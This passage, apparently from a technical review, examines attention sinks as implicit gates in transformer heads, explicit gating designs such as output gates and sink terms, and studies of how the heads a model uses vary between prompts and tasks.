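They make the argument precise by deriving an upper limit on how much a small change at one position can affect another position several layers later. The limit multiplies the attention weights along each path between the two positions and adds up the paths. For example, if a path passes through two layers with an attention weight of 0.5 in each, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the change can get through along it. If a sink takes 90% of the attention in both layers, the weights fall to 0.05 and only 0.0025 of the change can get through.

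This predicts stronger sinks in models that have more layers or are trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total amount of text the same. The models trained on 128 tokens at a time formed almost no sinks, and those trained on longer texts formed many more. They also counted the heads in Llama 3.1 models that give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. These made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model.

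They also replaced a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" with "best", and the change spread much further through the network when they removed the start marker. This evidence is less convincing because removing the marker may do other damage. In a small model trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model that has largely stopped working could also be more sensitive to small changes.

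This account is mostly compatible with gating. Barbero and colleagues write that sinks limit mixing by making heads inactive, and they give the apostrophe head as an example. A head can be inactive because its output would worsen the prediction at that token, and the same inactivity can keep the representations of different tokens from becoming too similar.

A head that attends to the sink on every prompt reduces mixing as well as one that attends to it only on some prompts, but only the second head gates. The figures for Llama 3.1 are averages over prompts, so they can't distinguish the two cases and aren't evidence for head gating.

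The accounts also differ over the sink's value. A sink can limit mixing even if its value is large, as long as that value doesn't depend on the text. Fesser and colleagues prove that if every position gives all its attention to the same sink, each receives the same vector, so the differences between positions don't change. Limiting mixing therefore doesn't by itself explain why the first token's values are close to zero in language models. Mutual reinforcement does explain this, because it assumes that anything the head adds would worsen the prediction.

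### How much the sink depends on the prompt

A gate can respond to the prompt only if some part of its calculation varies with the prompt. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the attention sink in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and found that much of what draws attention to it does not depend on the prompt.

GPT-2 adds a learned constant, the query bias b, to every query. Each attention score therefore includes a term that comes only from this bias and the key at position j:

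Δ_j = b · (W_K x_j)

This term doesn't depend on the vector at the reading position, so it raises or lowers the score of position j by the same amount for every reading position. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the term is far larger for the first position than for any other.

The reason lies in how GPT-2 represents word order. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. The first MLP layer turns the vector for position 1 into one with a few extremely large entries, and the key matrices in later layers line those entries up with the query bias. The researchers tested this on 300 texts, divided equally between ordinary language, mathematics problems and code. They cut each text to 40 tokens and measured the average attention that tokens in the second half gave to the first position:

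| Change | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed vectors of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the unprocessed vectors of positions 1 and 2 | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Set three key-matrix columns at the large entries to zero | 0.367 |
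| Set three random key-matrix columns to zero | 0.563 |

In GPT-2, erasing the first token's identity doesn't affect the sink, but changing the token's position vector almost removes the sink. The sink therefore depends on position. Removing the query bias leaves 45% of the attention, so the bias isn't the whole explanation.

The gate can vary even when the pull towards the sink is constant, because the sigmoid formula depends on the difference between the sink's score and the other scores. A constant sink score works like a threshold, and the head opens when another position matches the query well enough to exceed it. In the example with weights of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, raising the second token's score by 3.8 and leaving the sink's unchanged reduces the sink's weight to 0.2, which raises the gate from 0.1 to 0.8. Almost all of that 0.8 goes to the second token, so the same match opens the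 gate and directs the attention.

Guo and colleagues found a similarly steady sink in OLMo. They added 128 different tokens, one at a time, to the end of the same short text and recorded the scores in layer 24. The sinks' scores varied much less than those of other tokens. In both models, the prompt seems to control the gate mainly through the other tokens the head can attend to. In the conditional damping task, by contrast, the reading position's own vector determines whether it attends to the sink.

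Ran-Milo and colleagues averaged over all the heads in the layers they studied, so their figures don't show how much any one head's attention to the sink varies from text to text. They also point out that other models form sinks without a query bias or without position vectors of this kind. Those sinks must arise in some other way, and the prompt may influence them more than it does the sinks in GPT-2.

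## Models with explicit gates on attention

Fesser and colleagues tested whether built-in gates make sinks unnecessary, but their image models had hardly any no-op sinks to remove. Language models usually have many more, and several groups have trained them with different kinds of gate. Some gates remove nearly all the sinks. To do so, a gate must act on each head separately, respond to the current context and be able to close.

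### Two ways to close a head

One design multiplies a head's output by a gate. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, write it as

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(X W_θ)

Y is the head's weighted average of values, X is the matrix of vectors that enter the attention layer, W_θ is a learned matrix, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The gate can be one number for the whole head, as in Step 3.5 Flash, or a separate number for each entry of the head's output.

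A gate with a separate number for each component can change the direction of a head's output, while a single number can only make it longer or shorter. If a head's average is (3, 1), a single gate of 0.5 gives (1.5, 0.5), while separate gates of 1 and 0 give (3, 0). Separate gates replace the head's fixed matrix W_O W_V with W_O D W_V, where D has the gate values on its diagonal and changes with the prompt. This is a limited form of computation selection, and it comes from the added gate rather than the attention pattern.

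The other design changes the softmax. In gpt-oss, a pair of open models from OpenAI, each head has a learned number, called the sink, that adds one more term to the denominator:

A_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(sink) + Σ_k exp(s_k))

Here s_j is the score of position j. The effect is the same as adding an imaginary position whose value is always zero. As Fu and colleagues show, the head's output equals that of an ordinary softmax multiplied by

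G = σ(LSE − sink)

This is the formula for the implicit gate in an ordinary model, with a learned constant in place of the first token's score.

The constant acts as a threshold, much like the steady sinks in GPT-2 and OLMo. For example, if the constant is 0, its exponential is 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials that sum to 11.1, so the gate is 11.1 / 12.1, or 0.92. If no position matches the query well and all three scores are −2, the sum is 0.41 and the gate is 0.41 / 1.41, or 0.29.

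An output gate depends only on the vector at the reading position, so it can close a head even when a key matches the query perfectly. With a sink term, a strong enough match always opens the head.

Both designs are in use. Fu and colleagues list gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 as models with a sink term, and Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as models with output gates. They list Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 and Qwen3 under ordinary attention. They also trained models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters with each design. The sink term raised the average score on ten tests by 0.7 to 0.9 points and the output gate raised it by 0.1 to 0.9, so neither was clearly better.

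### Where the gate has to act

Qiu and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared more than 30 variants. For their main tests, they trained mixture-of-experts models on 400 billion tokens. These models had 15 billion parameters, with 2.54 billion active for each token. They put gates in five places: on the queries, the keys, the values, each head's output, and the output of the whole attention layer.

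Gates on the heads' outputs worked best, lowering perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 and raising accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 58.8% to 60.8%. Gates on the values lowered perplexity to 5.820. Gates in the other three places made almost no difference. Using the same number of extra parameters to add more heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

The gain was smaller in dense models with 1.7 billion parameters, where the researchers narrowed the MLP layers to offset the gate's parameters. After 3.5 trillion tokens of training, perplexity was 6.13 with gates and 6.18 without. Gates also made training more stable. In one comparison at a high learning rate, training failed without gates and succeeded with them.

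The researchers also measured how much attention went to the first token in the 15-billion-parameter models:

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Output, one number per entry | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Output, one number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
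| Output, same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Output, never below one half | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The gate in the last row responds to the input and acts on each head separately, but it can't reduce an output by more than half, and the sink stays almost as strong as with no gate. We should expect this if heads use the sink to write almost nothing.

The perplexities are weaker evidence about gating. When Qiu and colleagues rescaled each head's output to a standard size, without a gate, perplexity fell to 5.847, a drop two thirds as large as the best gate's. Rescaling can't bring a head's output close to zero. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gain to nonlinearity, since the value and output matrices normally act as one matrix and any nonlinear step between them lets the head compute more. A gate is also a nonlinear step, so the lower perplexity it gives doesn't show that closing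 heads was necessary.

Gates made a larger difference on long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained the models to handle 32,000 tokens, and at that length the gated and ordinary models scored about the same on RULER, a test of long-text abilities. After they stretched the models' position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ordinary one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt badly when the position encoding changes, but say they have no rigorous explanation.

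### What the gate has to depend on

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) varied what the gate could respond to. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They measured the sink ratio, the share of heads in which some position in the first half of a text receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

| What the gate depends on | Number of gates | Sink ratio |
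|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.0% |
| Vector at the current position | one per entry | 4.5% |
| Vector at the current position | one per head | 6.4% |
| Vector at the current position | one for all heads | 31.2% |
| Nothing (constant after training) | one per entry | 42.2% |
| Nothing (constant after training) | one per head | 41.3% |
| Nothing (constant after training) | one for all heads | 44.3% |
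| Position in the text | – | 41.1% |
| Embedding of the current token | – | 31.1% |

Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 in every row, so the differences in sinks don't come from some models being much worse than others.

Models with a constant gate for each head kept nearly all their sinks, so most sinks must be doing something that varies within or between texts. If they only suppressed the output of unneeded heads on every prompt, the constant gates could have replaced them.

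Most of that variation seems to depend on context. The vector at the current position carries context from earlier layers, while the token's embedding doesn't. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 that is active on code and dormant on Wikipedia. A gate computed from the embedding of "for" couldn't reproduce that difference, because it would have the same value in a Python loop and in an encyclopedia article.

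The gate based on token embeddings lowered the ratio to 31.1%, but this is hard to interpret because changing only the learning rate moved the ratio between 18.6% and 51.5%. A fall to about 5% is well below that range, and Qiu and colleagues found a similar fall in a different kind of model. In both studies, a gate shared by all the heads left much of the sink in place.

Sun and colleagues conclude that attention sinks are a form of implicit gating that responds to the input, and that a model stops forming them when it has an explicit gate that can do the same.

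### Abstaining and filtering

The gates on values in Qiu and colleagues' experiments improved performance but left strong sinks, so they must serve a partly different function. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* distinguishes two functions. A head abstains when it writes little or nothing because no token is relevant to its query. It filters when it suppresses a particular value because of its content. A head might need to filter because value vectors also carry information irrelevant to it.

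A gate on the values does some of both. If g_j is the gate at position j, we can rewrite the head's average as

Σ_j A_j g_j v_j = Z Σ_j Ã_j v_j

where Z = Σ_j A_j g_j and Ã_j = A_j g_j / Z. Suppose a head gives two positions a weight of 0.5 each, and their gates are 1 and 0.2. Z is then 0.6, and the new weights are 0.83 and 0.17. The gate has shifted the average towards one position, which is filtering, and shrunk the whole output by 40%, which resembles abstaining.

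To measure the two jobs separately, the study trained models of 10 to 350 million parameters, with three runs of each. It used a sink term like that of gpt-oss for abstaining and gates computed from each value for filtering. At 124 million parameters, the two mechanisms had very different effects on the first token:

| Model | Attention to first token | Length of its value relative to later tokens |
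|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 6.0% | 0.42 |
| Sink term | 0.5% | 0.99 |
| Gate on values | 7.1% | 1.16 |
| Sink term and gate on values | 0.8% | 0.99 |

With a sink term, the head no longer needs a real token as a sink, and the first token's value vector returns to ordinary length. A gate on the values alone leaves the sink in place, but the model no longer has to shrink the first token's value vector because the gate at that position closes instead.

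This makes sense because the gate at a position has the same value for every later position that attends to it, so it can't turn a head's output on at one token and off at the next. The head can still turn off its output at a particular token by moving its attention to a position whose gate is closed, so it still needs a sink.

Both mechanisms improved predictions slightly. At 10 million parameters, the sink term lowered the loss by 0.0185 from 4.21, and adding a value gate lowered it by another 0.0036. At 350 million, the largest size, the reductions were 0.0103 and 0.0089. The study concludes that filtering grows from a minor contribution to an equal one. But the sink term's gain at 350 million is very uncertain, because the three runs gave 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026.

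A control experiment shows that heads benefit from being able to reduce their total output. The study applied one of the value gates to the attention weights before the softmax made them sum to one, so the gate could only move attention between positions. It stayed almost fully open after training and brought no measurable gain.

The study also tested the two jobs by corrupting the shortest quarter of each head's values with material from unrelated text. At a moderate strength, this raised the loss of the ordinary 124-million-parameter model by 0.110, compared with 0.021 for the model with a sink term and 0.042 for the model with a gate that suppresses short values. The sink-term model had put 20% of its attention on the affected positions, compared with 36% in the ordinary model. The value-gate model had put more there, 44%, so its protection came from suppressing what it read.

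These gates on values respond to content, but not very flexibly. The token's identity explains about 80% of the variation in their settings. They suppress punctuation and words such as "the" and "and" most strongly. The study didn't train the output gate that Qiu and colleagues recommend, so its figures don't show how much that gate performs each of the two functions.

### Removing directions from a head's output

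Taylor (2026), in *Directional Routing in Transformers*, describes a gate that can remove part of what a head writes. Each head has four learned directions, d₁ to d₄. A small network, the router, gives each direction a number r between 0 and 1, and the head's output o becomes

o′ = o − Σ_k r_k (o · d_k) d_k

If a head's output o is (3, 1) and one direction is (0, 1), setting that direction's r to 1 and every other r to 0 changes the output to (3, 0). Setting every r to 0 leaves the output unchanged. Like a gate with one number per entry, this gate changes the operation a head performs as well as the operation's strength.

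Taylor trained a model with 433 million parameters this way. Switching off the router cut its accuracy at continuing repeated sequences from 93.4% to zero, while removing the three heads he had identified as induction heads left accuracy at 92.5%. Switching off the router also reduced the probability of the correct answer to almost zero on all eight factual prompts he tried.

He concludes that coordination between heads matters more than any single head. But the model was never trained without its router, so switching the router off may simply have broken the model, as zero ablation can. The results also don't show that the important settings depend on the prompt. Switching off the router did the most damage in the layer where its settings varied least between code, mathematics, prose and factual text.

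The evidence is also limited. Taylor worked alone and trained each model once. The router lowered perplexity by 52% on a set of short passages totalling 1,264 tokens, but the model with the router did slightly worse than the ordinary model on six of seven standard tests.

The design may also be flawed, because the router's input is the average of the vectors at every position in the text, which would include tokens the model has yet to predict. Taylor doesn't explain how he prevents this. If later tokens do reach the router, the lower perplexity could come partly from information about the tokens being predicted. The router helped most at the first ten positions, where knowing the rest of the text would be most useful, and much less after the first hundred. Taylor attributes this pattern to the averaging, which discards information about position.

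### Were the sinks gates all along?

Like the implicit gate that a sink provides, the gates that remove sinks act on each head separately, depend on the current context and can close almost completely. When a gate lacks any one of these properties, much of the sink remains. This suggests that most sinks in ordinary language models probably have something to do with gating.

Output gates greatly reduce the extremely large entries that often appear in the first token's residual stream vector, but two results suggest that this reduction alone doesn't explain why the sinks disappear. Qiu and colleagues found that gates on values reduced the entries almost as much but left far stronger sinks. Sun and colleagues nearly eliminated the large entries by changing how the model normalises its vectors, and the sink ratio was still 42.0%.

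Even so, these experiments, like those with fixed attention patterns, compare separately trained models, which may solve the same problem in different ways. They show that a model uses a gate when it has one, but not that every sink in an ordinary model acts as a gate.

Sinks can also become rarer without a gate. When Sun and colleagues gave each head vectors of 8 entries instead of 128, the sink ratio fell to 4.1%, although perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.3. They think small heads have too little room to keep the sink's key apart from the others. In another experiment, they trained a model to predict only tokens after the first 1,024. The sink ratio fell to 13.0%, and perplexity did not rise. They conclude that heads use sinks mainly to ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

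The sink ratio in that last result was measured on texts of 64 tokens. The model had never learned to predict a token so early in a text, and its heads may behave differently at later positions. Still, the result shows that a low sink ratio does not prove that something has replaced a gate.

The two measures of sinks also don't distinguish a head that writes nothing from one that broadcasts, and many sinks in Fesser and colleagues' gated image model did broadcast. Some sinks in gated language models don't seem to be closed gates either. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* reports that gpt-oss-20b gives its sink terms between a third and a half of all attention. But in six of its layers, 9% to 17% of the remaining attention goes to the first token, whose value vector in those layers is at least as long as an ordinary token's, so a head that attends to it is reading something from it.

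Fu and colleagues report that the first token still attracts substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, even though the model has a sink term. They suggest that such a model may have several gates at once, some built in and others formed during training.

Researchers could add gates to a trained model that lacks them, continue its training, and compare each head before and after. If a head had been using its sink as a gate, its new gate should close at the tokens where it used to attend to the sink, and its attention to the sink should fall. If the head had been using its sink to broadcast information, it should keep attending to the sink, because closing the gate would remove information that later layers use.

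## How much the set of active heads changes between prompts

If attention reconfigures the network for each prompt, different prompts should depend on different heads. The head in Llama 2 that is active on code and dormant on Wikipedia fits this idea, but it is only one head. Several groups have since measured head activity or importance across whole models. They find many heads that matter little for a given prompt or task, but they don't report how much the sets of active heads overlap between prompts.

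### Tokens, prompts and tasks

A head's activity can vary between the tokens of one text, between prompts, or between tasks. An average taken at one of these levels hides any variation below it. Suppose a layer has four heads, and we measure how open each head's gate is on two prompts:

| Head | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
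| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Heads A and B never change, while C and D swap places. Averages alone make C and D look like steady heads of medium strength. Counting the open heads also misses the swap, because there are two on each prompt.

### Twelve measures of inactivity

The broadest survey comes from Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. Earlier researchers had permanently removed heads from translation models with little loss. This study instead removed a different set of heads for each prompt, using one of six basic scores to choose them:

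| Score | A head counts as inactive if the score is |
|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | high |
| Average entropy of the attention pattern (how widely it spreads) | low |
| Length of the first token's value vector | low |
| Average length of all value vectors | low |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | low |
| Average length of the head's output over all tokens | low |

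Dividing each score by its average for the same layer gives a second version, which makes twelve scores in total. This matters because typical lengths differ so much between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1 may be the longest in the first layer and the shortest in the last.

The experiment ran each prompt, scored every head, and set a head's output to zero if its score passed a threshold. This choice applied to the whole prompt, so the set of active heads could vary between prompts but not between tokens in the same prompt.

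The tests covered 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On average, 12.2% of the heads could be removed while keeping accuracy on MMLU within 1% of the original, with a range of 5.8% to 20.6% across models. The average was 21.4% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and 14.5% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. These averages are slightly overstated because they use whichever score worked best for each model on the test itself.

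Selecting heads by their attention to the first token made it possible to remove only 4.6% of heads on MMLU. The most reliable of the twelve scores was the average length of a head's output relative to its layer, which was the best score for 8 of the 14 models. Attention sinks may still be closely related to inactivity, because a score based only on the first token misses some of them. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token as its sink, and OLMo 2 models use two sinks.

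Identifying inactive heads this way doesn't save any computation, because the model has to run each head to get the output that the best score requires. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that a future design could use a router to pick the heads in advance.

### A small output is not an unused head

The thresholds for calling a head "inactive" were loose enough to include heads that still write a fair amount. Selecting 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU meant including some whose average output was up to 46% as long as their layer's average. The model can do without many of these heads, but not all of them are gated off.

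A head can also have a small average output and still matter. The MMLU prompts contain five worked examples before the question and are about 3,000 tokens long. If a head writes a vector of length 30 at one token and nothing at the other 2,999, its average output length is 0.01, even if the answer depends on that one vector. Measuring the output at the last token avoids this problem for information the head adds there, but not for information it adds at an earlier token and another head then collects.

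The length of a head's output also doesn't measure how much later layers use it. Suppose one head writes (10, 0), another writes (0, 0.5), and a later neuron multiplies the first entry by 0 and the second by 20. The neuron gets 0 from the long vector and 10 from the short one. Two large outputs can also cancel. If one head writes (3, 0) and another writes (−3, 0), removing only one of them changes the result, but removing both does not.

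Removing heads is therefore a better test than measuring them, but multiple-choice accuracy is a coarse measure of the effect. It changes only when the model's top-ranked option changes, so a model can become much less certain of its answer without scoring lower. Other heads may also compensate for the missing ones. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested only single predictions, and they point out that in longer answers, one wrongly removed head could spoil everything that follows.

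### Whether the same heads stay idle

Fu and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that the set of active heads is fixed. They write that removing over 25% of heads preserves accuracy because these heads contribute little to any task. A few models reach 25% on PIQA, but the averages on all three tests are lower. More importantly, the heads to remove were chosen separately for each prompt, so the experiment can't show that one set is dispensable on all prompts.

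The survey's closest evidence on this is a comparison of layers in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. The researchers set thresholds so that 15% of heads counted as inactive on each of three benchmarks. When they classified heads by output length, each layer's share of inactive heads stayed about the same across benchmarks. When they classified heads by attention to the first token, the shares changed a lot. On MMLU, more than 60% of the heads in layer 23 counted as inactive, while on PIQA the inactive heads were concentrated in early layers and included more than 50% of the heads in layer 3.

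The share of idle heads in a layer can stay the same from one prompt to the next even if different heads are idle. Each layer of this model has 32 heads, so five idle heads on one prompt and five different ones on the next would both give a share of about 16%.

The researchers also tracked three texts in the same model as each grew to about 500 tokens. Measured by the length of each head's output vector, the share of inactive heads fluctuated while the texts were short and then settled. They conclude that inactivity depends on context, which is nearly the opposite of what Fu and colleagues cite them for. But three texts is a small sample, and the shares again don't show how many individual heads switched between active and inactive.

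Comparing the idle heads on different prompts in the same data would help to settle this. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues already measured how far their scores agree by dividing the number of heads that two scores both select by the number that at least one selects. The same ratio could be used to compare two prompts. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads and 100 are idle on each prompt. The ratio would be 1 if they were the same 100, and about 0.05 if each prompt's idle heads were a random draw, since only about 10 would coincide. A second test would be to remove the heads that are idle on one prompt while the model answers another. If accuracy did not fall, a fixed set would be enough to explain the results.

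### Head collapse

Fu and colleagues define a head's importance as its average gate over all tokens in a batch of text, using the sink formula for models without built-in gates. In models from the Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss families, they find that some heads have high importance and many have very little. They call this head collapse, by analogy with mixture-of-experts models that come to rely on a few experts. The collapse is more severe in larger models.

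They then compared several datasets in 2-billion-parameter models they had trained themselves. Within a layer, activity was concentrated in a few heads, which were nearly the same for every dataset. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that a network uses very different heads for different tasks.

This evidence shows less about differences between prompts or tokens, because each importance score averages over all of them. Heads like C and D could alternate in importance throughout a dataset without affecting its averages. A head with a low score may also be specialised rather than idle. For example, the Gemma 7B head that responds to apostrophes would score low on most texts because apostrophes are rare.

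The importance score also measures attention to the sink, not the size of the head's output. The two match only if the first token's value vector is close to zero, which may not hold in every head. Fu and colleagues set this vector to zero in only the heads of Qwen3-8B that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention, and the model's average score on nine tests stayed at 70.4. When they did so in every head, the average fell to 64.1, and MMLU fell from 75.4 to 50.3. The fall was much smaller in Qwen3-14B, from 66.9 to 65.9. At least in the smaller model, some heads seem to get useful information from the first token, which their importance scores leave out.

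### Training the heads to share the work

To counter head collapse, Fu and colleagues added a penalty for uneven importance to the training objective:

λ Σ N (s / m)²

The sum runs over layers. N is the number of heads in a layer, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of their importance scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If four heads have scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean is 0.3 and s / m is about 1.15. If all four score 0.3, s / m is zero.

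The penalty applies to averages over a batch, so it doesn't require every head to be equally active on every token. Heads C and D, for example, would satisfy it perfectly.

The researchers trained models of three sizes with ordinary attention, a sink term or output gates, each with and without the penalty. The penalty raised the average score on ten tests by 0.15 to 1.40 points in all nine comparisons. In the 2-billion-parameter models, it also made the heads more evenly active and made the most active heads vary with the dataset.

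Transformers can therefore learn to vary which heads they use between kinds of text more than they normally do. The small gains in score may not come from this variation, since the penalty also makes the model use more heads. But the comparison suggests that ordinary training produces a fairly stable division of labour between heads, at least averaged over a whole dataset.

This division is hard to change once established. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B with the same penalty left the dominant heads dominant and made nearly all the others highly active too, which satisfied the penalty without making the model more selective. The work spread more evenly across the remaining heads only after the researchers exempted the most important heads in each layer. With this exemption, fine-tuning with the penalty gave Llama 3.1-8B an average of 59.0 on reasoning tests, compared with 56.5 without it.

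The timing of the collapse fits the idea that a few heads can dominate only once heads have a gate. The imbalance rose sharply early in training in models with built-in output gates, but gradually in models with ordinary attention. Fu and colleagues hypothesize that the growth was gradual because the model first had to form a sink with a small value vector.

### Finding the heads a task needs

Whether a head is active is a separate question from whether a task requires it. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) address the second question in *Causal Head Gating* by multiplying each head's output by a number between 0 and 1. They freeze the model's weights and use gradient descent to find the numbers that make the model best at predicting the correct answers in a dataset.

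A number close to 1 could mean that the model needs the head or that the head makes no difference. To tell these apart, they continue the fitting twice, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. This gives each head one of three roles:

| Role | Pushed towards 1 | Pushed towards 0 | Effect of removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | performance gets worse |
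| Interfering | low | low | performance improves |
| Irrelevant | high | low | no effect |

They applied the method to four Llama 3 models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, repeating each fit with ten random seeds. On mathematics problems, 52.6% of heads were facilitating and 39.0% were irrelevant. On syntax questions, 25.6% were facilitating and 63.0% were irrelevant, and the figures for common-sense questions were similar. The number of heads a model needs therefore varies considerably with the task.

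These shares of irrelevant heads are much larger than the 12% that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove. One likely reason is that gradient descent searches for a combination of heads that the model doesn't need, whereas the earlier study applied a simple threshold to each head.

The random seeds often disagreed about which heads were facilitating. The table gives the range over the four models:

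| Task | Facilitating with all ten seeds | Facilitating with at least one seed |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7% to 1.5% | 67.9% to 72.8% |
| Common sense | 3.0% to 18.7% | 56.6% to 75.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.3% to 38.3% | 74.4% to 81.1% |

If either of two heads can supply a piece of information, the push towards 0 will remove one and keep the other. Which one it keeps may depend on the seed, so the same head can look essential in one fit and irrelevant in the next. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that overlap little and are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

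This dependence makes it difficult to count how many heads change between prompts. If several sets of heads would work for a prompt, no single set is necessary. The table doesn't show variation between prompts, because each fit used one number per head for the whole dataset. All ten seeds used the same prompts, weights and task, and only the fitted numbers differed.

### One task, two kinds of prompt

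Nam and colleagues also compared two ways of setting the same task in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For the task of giving a word's opposite, one kind of prompt contains ten examples, from which the model has to infer what to do. The other states the instruction and gives one example. They fitted a single set of numbers that preserved performance on one kind of prompt and destroyed it on the other. They did this on five tasks and tested the result on a sixth. When the sixth task was turning singular nouns into plurals, the accuracies were:

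| Kind of prompt to preserve | Accuracy with ten examples | Accuracy with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Both (no heads suppressed) | 98% | 98% |
| Ten examples | 92% | 0% |
| Instruction | 0% | 21% |

The separation is clean in one direction but much less clean in the other. Performance on the preserved prompts held up well on four of the six tasks when those prompts contained examples, and on three when they contained instructions.

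This is fairly strong evidence that different prompts depend on different heads even when the right answer is the same. The heads were also not chosen for the task used in the test, so the result is less likely to come from a quirk of that task. But the experiment compares two broad kinds of prompt, not individual prompts. It also shows which heads the model depends on, not which are active, so the heads for inferring a task from examples may be just as active when the prompt contains an instruction.

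The result doesn't favour computation selection over information routing. A model has to collect information from ten word pairs when it infers a task from examples, but from a sentence when it follows an instruction. Different heads could collect the information in each case even if the rest of the model then produced the plural in the same way.

Training also affects how much the needed heads differ between tasks. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, trained two small models of the same design, with six layers and a gate on every head. One was trained only on its final prediction, while the other was also trained to predict the next token after every layer. In the model trained at every layer, removing two heads that track names impaired capitalisation but had little effect on choosing a pronoun's gender. In the other model, removing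 the corresponding heads affected gender more than capitalisation. These tests had only 8 and 16 cases.

Kerce also removed the same two heads on 50 sentences with ambiguous pronouns. In the model with extra training signals, the effect on the probability of the correct answer had a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points across sentences. In the other model it was 0.6 points, probably because other parts of the network compensated. Such compensation can hide differences in how a model depends on its heads from prompt to prompt.

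### Easy and hard facts

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that the heads needed to recall facts change with the difficulty of the facts in one of two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, but not in the other. Pythia uses standard attention, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values but have separate queries.

Venkatesh tested each model on the facts it could recall and then on the easier facts that every model in its family could recall. There were 84 of these easier facts for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5. For each set, he removed heads one at a time until accuracy had fallen by 80%:

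| Model | Easier facts as a share of all it recalls | Heads removed, all facts it recalls | Heads removed, easier facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 24% | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, all three sizes | 70% to 86% | 1 | 1 |

The most important heads and layers changed between the two sets of facts in the two larger Pythia models but stayed the same in Qwen2.5. Venkatesh attributes this difference to grouped-query attention, but accepts that the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the model families also differ in their training data, tokenisers and training methods. The prompts also differed, since Pythia had to complete sentences and Qwen2.5 had to answer questions.

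The sets of facts are another problem, because the easier facts make up only 24% of those that Pythia-6.9B recalls, compared with 70% for Qwen2.5-7B. The two conditions are therefore much more alike for Qwen2.5, and we should expect less change between them whatever kind of attention it uses. Among the Pythia models, the count also changes less when the sets are more alike. It changes most in Pythia-6.9B, where the sets overlap least, and not at all in Pythia-160M, where they are nearly identical.

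The counts for the two families also measure different things, because removing one set of values disrupts six or seven heads in Qwen2.5, where heads share values, but only one head in Pythia. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical values are in the first layer, both for recalling facts and for Wang and colleagues' sentences about Mary and John. If the model needs those values for almost any text, removing them will do the same damage on easy and hard facts, even if later layers use quite different heads for each. The paper is inconsistent about Qwen2.5-0.5B, for which the text gives eight removals instead of one.

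The Pythia results suggest that a standard transformer can depend on different heads for different groups of facts. They don't show how much the set of heads changes from one fact to the next. The stability of this set in Qwen2.5 is weak evidence that grouped-query attention prevents such changes.

### What makes a head's activity change

Even if a study found that most heads switch on and off between prompts, attention need not be the cause. A head's output depends on its values as well as its attention pattern. Suppose a head gives two positions a weight of 0.5 each on both of two prompts:

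| Prompt | Values | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) and (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.1) |

The head has the same attention pattern on both prompts but, measured by the length of its output vector, is active on the first and almost inactive on the second. The difference is due entirely to the vectors it reads, whose contents may come from earlier MLP layers.

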